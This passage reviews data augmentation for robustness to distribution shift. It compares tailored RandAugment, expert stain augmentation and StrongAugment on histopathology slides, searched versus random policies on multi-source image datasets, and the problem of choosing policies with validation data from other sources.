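Without augmentation, CLIP scores 13 points higher than the smaller networks on new cameras and 31 points higher on the new hospital. Both gains are larger than those from targeted augmentation on the smaller networks. With CLIP, Copy-Paste still adds 2.0 points on new cameras, compared with 6.3 on the smaller networks, and Stain Color Jitter adds 1.1 on the new hospital, compared with 25.3. Those 1.1 points remove more than a quarter of CLIP's remaining errors. Accuracy on known hospitals did not rise, so the gain can't come from better accuracy in general. Gao and colleagues did not fine-tune CLIP with RandAugment. If RandAugment's benefit shrinks in the same proportion as that of targeted augmentation, it would add about one point on new cameras and less than half a point on the new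 hospital.

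## Automatic policies chosen for tissue slides from many hospitals

On Camelyon17, the gain from RandAugment was about two fifths of the gain from randomizing the dyes. RandAugment's operations came from work on everyday photographs, and Cubuk and colleagues tuned its two settings for clean accuracy. Someone who expects slides from other hospitals can change both the operations and the settings. In *Tailoring automated data augmentation to H&E-stained histopathology*, Faryna, van der Laak and Litjens (2021) added dye operations to RandAugment's list and chose its settings based partly on results on slides from outside hospitals.

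### Why slides differ between hospitals

Slides differ in colour and contrast because laboratories use different chemicals and protocols to stain tissue with haematoxylin and eosin. The scanners that digitize the slides add to these differences, because each brand has its own optics and image-processing filters.

These differences appear even when the tissue is nearly identical. In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) cut thin neighbouring sections from three prostate specimens. Four laboratories of one Finnish hospital group stained them on three types of glass slide, and two scanners digitized each slide. The resulting 72 images varied considerably in appearance.

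Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, compared two ways to handle colour differences between laboratories. Stain normalization recolours all images to match a common standard. Stain augmentation varies the colours of the training images so widely that they should include whatever colours another laboratory produces. The researchers tested both methods on four tasks with slides from nine laboratories.

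HED-light, one of the augmentations from Tellez and colleagues, became the expert-designed standard that Faryna and colleagues tried to beat. It mirrors, rescales and bends the patches, adds noise and blur, and changes brightness and contrast. It also changes the amount of each dye slightly and independently, much as Stain Color Jitter does. Tellez and colleagues set all the ranges by looking at the altered images.

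### RandAugment with dye operations

Faryna and colleagues removed *posterize*, *solarize* and *invert* because these make tissue look unrealistic. They added one operation that shifts the amounts of dye and another that shifts hue and saturation. Their list again has 14 operations. If the program draws three of them independently, as in the original RandAugment, 37% of training patches get at least one of the new operations.

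They also replaced the single magnitude used for every operation with a new one drawn each time between zero and an upper limit. They searched over limits from 0 to 15 and over zero to three operations per patch, at most 64 combinations. Three operations with a limit of 5 worked best. If 15 corresponds to the end of each range, this setting rotates a patch by at most 30 degrees.

Faryna and colleagues worked with 50 slides from Camelyon17's five centres. They trained the networks only on slides from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They used slides from two of the other four centres, together with some Radboud slides, for validation, and slides from the remaining two for testing. They repeated the experiment for all six ways of dividing the four centres.

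Their score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen tumour patch a higher tumour score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows each centre's average AUC when it was a test centre.

| Training | CWH | LPE | RH | UMCU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 0.740 | 0.255 | 0.697 | 0.108 | 0.450 |
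| Stain normalization alone | 0.863 | 0.928 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.893 |
| Tailored RandAugment, constant magnitude | 0.963 | 0.902 | 0.943 | 0.959 | 0.942 |
| Expert-designed augmentation | 0.953 | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.965 | 0.958 |
| Tailored RandAugment, random magnitudes | 0.967 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.982 | 0.964 |

Without augmentation, the networks did far worse than guessing at two centres. An AUC of 0.108 means that they rated a healthy patch as more likely to be tumour than an actual tumour patch 89% of the time. A network that had failed to recognize tumours would score about 0.5, so these networks must have relied on a cue that indicated the opposite class at the new centre. That cue was probably stain colour, because normalizing it alone raised the AUC there to 0.965.

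Random magnitudes beat a constant one by 0.022, although Cubuk and colleagues found no difference on CIFAR-10. The best constant magnitude was 3, and random magnitudes with a limit of 5 average 2.5, so the benefit seems to come from variety rather than greater strength. Faryna and colleagues suggest that variety matters more here because the data contain few independent examples. The roughly 1.5 million patches all come from 50 slides.

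The tailored policy's lead over the expert-designed one is much less secure. Faryna and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but it may not hold at a fifth outside centre, which matters more. The tailored policy was ahead by 0.014, 0.008 and 0.017 at three centres and behind by 0.016 at LPE. Because the differences vary so much, the standard error of the average over four centres is about 0.0075, which is larger than the lead of 0.006. The experiment supports a tie between a search over two settings and ranges that experts had set by eye.

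Neither policy was chosen entirely independently of the test centres. Each outside centre served for validation in three of the six divisions, and Faryna and colleagues report a single best pair of settings. If they used that pair in all six divisions, every test centre had some influence on it. They chose HED-light because it had scored highest in tests by Tellez and colleagues, which included the same four centres.

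The experiment also doesn't show how much the new operations contributed, because both RandAugment rows in the table use the tailored list rather than the original one.

### Wider random operations without tuning

Pohjonen and colleagues compared the tailored version with ordinary RandAugment and TrivialAugment on prostate cancer. They also introduced StrongAugment, a random method that alters images much more drastically. It applies two to five different operations to each image, with at most one rotation, shift or shear so that the tissue stays in view. Its list of operations adds hue, gamma (a non-linear change of brightness), greyscale, and separate changes to the red, green and blue channels. They made the operations' ranges as wide as possible, without training any networks to choose them.

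All four methods scored about the same on an unaltered outside dataset from the Netherlands. When the researchers altered its images, StrongAugment remained accurate, while the accuracy of the other methods often fell sharply. With brightness doubled, StrongAugment's AUC was 0.461 higher than TrivialAugment's. TrivialAugment's brightness operation can brighten images by almost that much, so including the right operation is not always enough. TrivialAugment applies this operation to only one image in 14, and rarely near full strength. Pohjonen and colleagues suspect that StrongAugment benefits from combining wider ranges with more operations per image.

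Artificially altered slides favour the method with the widest list of alterations, so the 72 real scans are a better test. StrongAugment's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's on 24 of these scans, than TrivialAugment's on 28 and than the tailored version's on 10. It was at least 0.03 lower on only one scan. Tailoring the operations cut by more than half the number of scans on which RandAugment was clearly worse. The scans cover a wide range of stains and scanners, but they come from only three specimens and so include very little variation between patients.

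RandAugment and its tailored version might have done better with new settings. Pohjonen and colleagues used values from earlier work, and those for the tailored version had been tuned on lymph node slides. Even so, StrongAugment needed no slides from other hospitals to choose its settings, and it beat a policy that had been tuned on such slides.

StrongAugment's success also contradicts the assumption that unrealistic images hurt performance on tissue slides. The method includes *posterize* and *solarize*, two of the operations that Faryna and colleagues removed. Strong distortion may help when it makes stain colour useless as a cue, even if the resulting colours could never occur in a laboratory.

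### Geometric and colour operations

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis, uses Camelyon17 to compare the full version of RandAugment with one that only changes geometry and one that only changes colour. The comparison also includes two simpler alternatives, one that changes brightness and contrast and one that applies random colour changes. The experiment first appeared in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*.

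The training method differs from ordinary augmentation. The network learns to classify the original patch x, and a penalty discourages it from changing its prediction when it sees an altered version x̃. It minimizes

loss(x) + λ · d(f(x), f(x̃)),

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and d measures how far two such lists differ. After each step, the program updates the weight of the penalty:

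new λ = max(0, λ + η(d − γ)).

Here γ is the largest difference the method allows between the two predictions, and η is a step size. If they differ by more than γ, the penalty grows until the network reduces the difference to γ or less.

In Robey's main method, a second neural network produces x̃. This network learns from the training hospitals' data to make a patch look as if it came from another hospital while keeping the pattern of cells. The method reached 94.8% accuracy on the new hospital, compared with 73.3% for plain training. Robey attributes the gain to the changes in colour and brightness the network learned to make.

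Replacing the learned alterations with any of the five standard kinds also gave strong results, though none matched them. The geometric version of RandAugment did well even though it can't change the stain at all, so the experiment doesn't show that colour matters most. The penalty may account for much of the benefit. In a separate test with coloured digits, learned alterations raised average accuracy from 36.7% to 48.3% when Robey used them as ordinary augmentation, and the full method with the penalty reached 68.5%. The Camelyon17 experiment therefore gives little indication of what each half of RandAugment contributes as ordinary augmentation.

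Another kind of shift provides more direct evidence for colour operations. *Adversarial and Random Transformations for Robust Domain Adaptation and Generalization* (2022) divides random operations in the same way on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When the network could also learn from unlabelled images in the test style, colour operations alone gave the highest accuracy of the individual strategies. Without such images, the best result came from combining random colour operations with geometric distortions chosen to be hard for the network. Much of the difference between a photograph and a painting is in colour and texture, so these results again fit the idea that the operations should resemble the shift.

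Colour operations for tissue slides may not need to model the dyes. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* reports that changing hue and saturation was enough to match the quality that Tellez and colleagues had achieved. RandAugment's *color* operation changes saturation, but nothing in its standard list shifts hue, which may explain part of its deficit on slides from a new hospital. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (2024) also supports designing augmentation around the stain, because stain augmentation and self-supervised learning (pretraining without labels) consistently did best in its comparison of methods for unfamiliar slides.

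### Searched and random policies on other shifts

None of these slide experiments included a policy found by an AutoAugment-style search. In *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues (2023) compared AutoAugment with random policies on five collections of images, each from several sources. The collections included PACS and TerraIncognita, which has camera-trap photographs from four locations. For each collection, they left out each source in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the one left out.

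The table gives accuracy in percent. "Known" means held-out images from the training sources. The row without a policy still includes mirroring, crops and slight colour changes. "Wider" means ranges larger than TrivialAugment's usual wide ones.

| Policy | TerraIncognita, known | TerraIncognita, new | All five, known | All five, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not listed | 47.8 | not listed | 64.2 |
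| RandAugment | 91.2 | 44.7 | 84.2 | 64.3 |
| TrivialAugment, wide | 90.9 | 47.8 | 84.4 | 64.7 |
| AutoAugment | 90.1 | 48.0 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| TrivialAugment, wider | 89.7 | 48.3 | 84.0 | 65.0 |

AutoAugment beat RandAugment by 0.6 points on new sources, but the whole lead comes from TerraIncognita, and their averages on the other four collections are identical. TrivialAugment with the wider ranges uses no search and matched AutoAugment, so these results don't show that searching for clean accuracy finds policies that help under shift.

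On TerraIncognita, RandAugment lowered accuracy at new locations from 47.8% to 44.7%. The 47.8% figure, for training without a policy, comes from earlier papers, but AutoAugment and TrivialAugment also did about three points better than RandAugment in the same setup. Each result averages three runs, and RandAugment's varied by 1.4 points, so the size of the loss is uncertain. On iWildCam, RandAugment improved scores on new cameras, so a generic policy can evidently help with one set of camera traps and hurt with another.

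The ranking of policies on TerraIncognita reverses completely between known and new locations. RandAugment had the highest accuracy at known locations and the lowest at new ones. In the averages over all five collections, the two best policies on new sources are the two worst on known ones, but the order within each pair is not exactly reversed, and the policies differ by at most half a point on known sources. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues overstate the pattern when they describe these averages as reversed too.

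They also tried to get the benefit of wide ranges without the damage. Their program makes a mild and a drastic version of each image, and trains on the drastic one only if it is hard for the current network but not too hard for a slowly updated copy of it. Rejecting the most extreme images in this way mainly restored accuracy on known sources, which rose from 84.0% to 84.5%. Accuracy on new sources rose only from 65.0% to 65.2%.

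### Validation images from another source

Choosing among the four policies on TerraIncognita by accuracy at known locations would have meant picking RandAugment, which was the least accurate at new locations. The same can happen with sound. Gao and colleagues trained networks to identify birds from recordings, and the table gives the networks' macro F1 in percent. SpecAugment, a common method for audio, hides strips of the image that shows a sound's frequencies over time.

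| Augmentation | Known sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| SpecAugment | 71.4 | 22.8 |
| Mixup | 74.0 | 26.3 |
| Colour changes | 73.8 | 26.1 |

All three augmentations raised the score on known sources and lowered it on new ones. Standard errors are about one point, so only SpecAugment's drop is clearly larger than the noise. These augmentations were not chosen by a policy search, but a search that scored them on known sources would have accepted all three.

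Validation images from another hospital correct this error because the policy is then chosen for its accuracy under shift. But they are expensive to label, since this takes experts, and slides used to choose a policy can no longer serve as an independent test. The images might also be more valuable for training, since labelled photographs from more places improved results on iWildCam far more than any augmentation did.

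A policy can also overfit to the validation hospitals. If one policy's advantage over another varies between hospitals with a standard deviation s, the average advantage measured over H hospitals has a standard error of about s/√H, however many patches each hospital supplies. In the results of Faryna and colleagues, s is about 0.015 for the tailored policy's advantage over the expert-designed one. With two validation hospitals the standard error is 0.011, nearly twice the average advantage of 0.006. In their test scores, the expert-designed policy does better across LPE and RH, but the tailored one does better across CWH and UMCU. A search over dozens of settings is more likely to pick a winner by chance, because it makes many more comparisons.

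The constant-magnitude version of RandAugment shows signs of this, with an average AUC of 0.957 at the validation centres but 0.942 at the test centres. With random magnitudes, the two averages were 0.966 and 0.964. Besides influencing the policy, the validation centres determined when training stopped and which version of the network to keep. Without any augmentation, the AUC at UMCU was 0.838 when UMCU and LPE were the validation centres and at most 0.115 in every other division. The choice of validation slides apparently could have a large effect on the network's performance, although chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

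Testing on several outside datasets can still miss a weakness in an augmentation policy. In the prostate experiments, Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks on slides from 30 Helsinki patients. Networks trained with RandAugment or its tailored version did about as well as those trained with StrongAugment on four further datasets from Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands, but their AUC was only 0.6 to 0.7 on a fifth, from Vancouver.

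Pohjonen and colleagues therefore recommend adding copies of the validation images with altered colours, brightness or compression. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) develops the same idea for training images that all come from one source. In its experiments, methods chosen on altered validation images were considerably more accurate on real shifts than methods chosen on unaltered ones. The validation alterations need to be independent of the training ones, since otherwise a policy search would select the operations it is tested on. They also have to resemble the real shift in some way, so choosing them requires the same kind of knowledge as designing a targeted augmentation.

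Searches in other areas of medicine have built the shift into training. *AADG* (2022) describes a policy search for outlining structures in photographs of the retina. It trains three networks together: one draws the outlines, one predicts which source an image came from, and a controller proposes six augmentation policies at a time. The source classifier gives the search information about differences between clinics that clean accuracy doesn't capture. But it can learn only the differences among the training sources, so the search can't prepare for a new camera with an unfamiliar defect.
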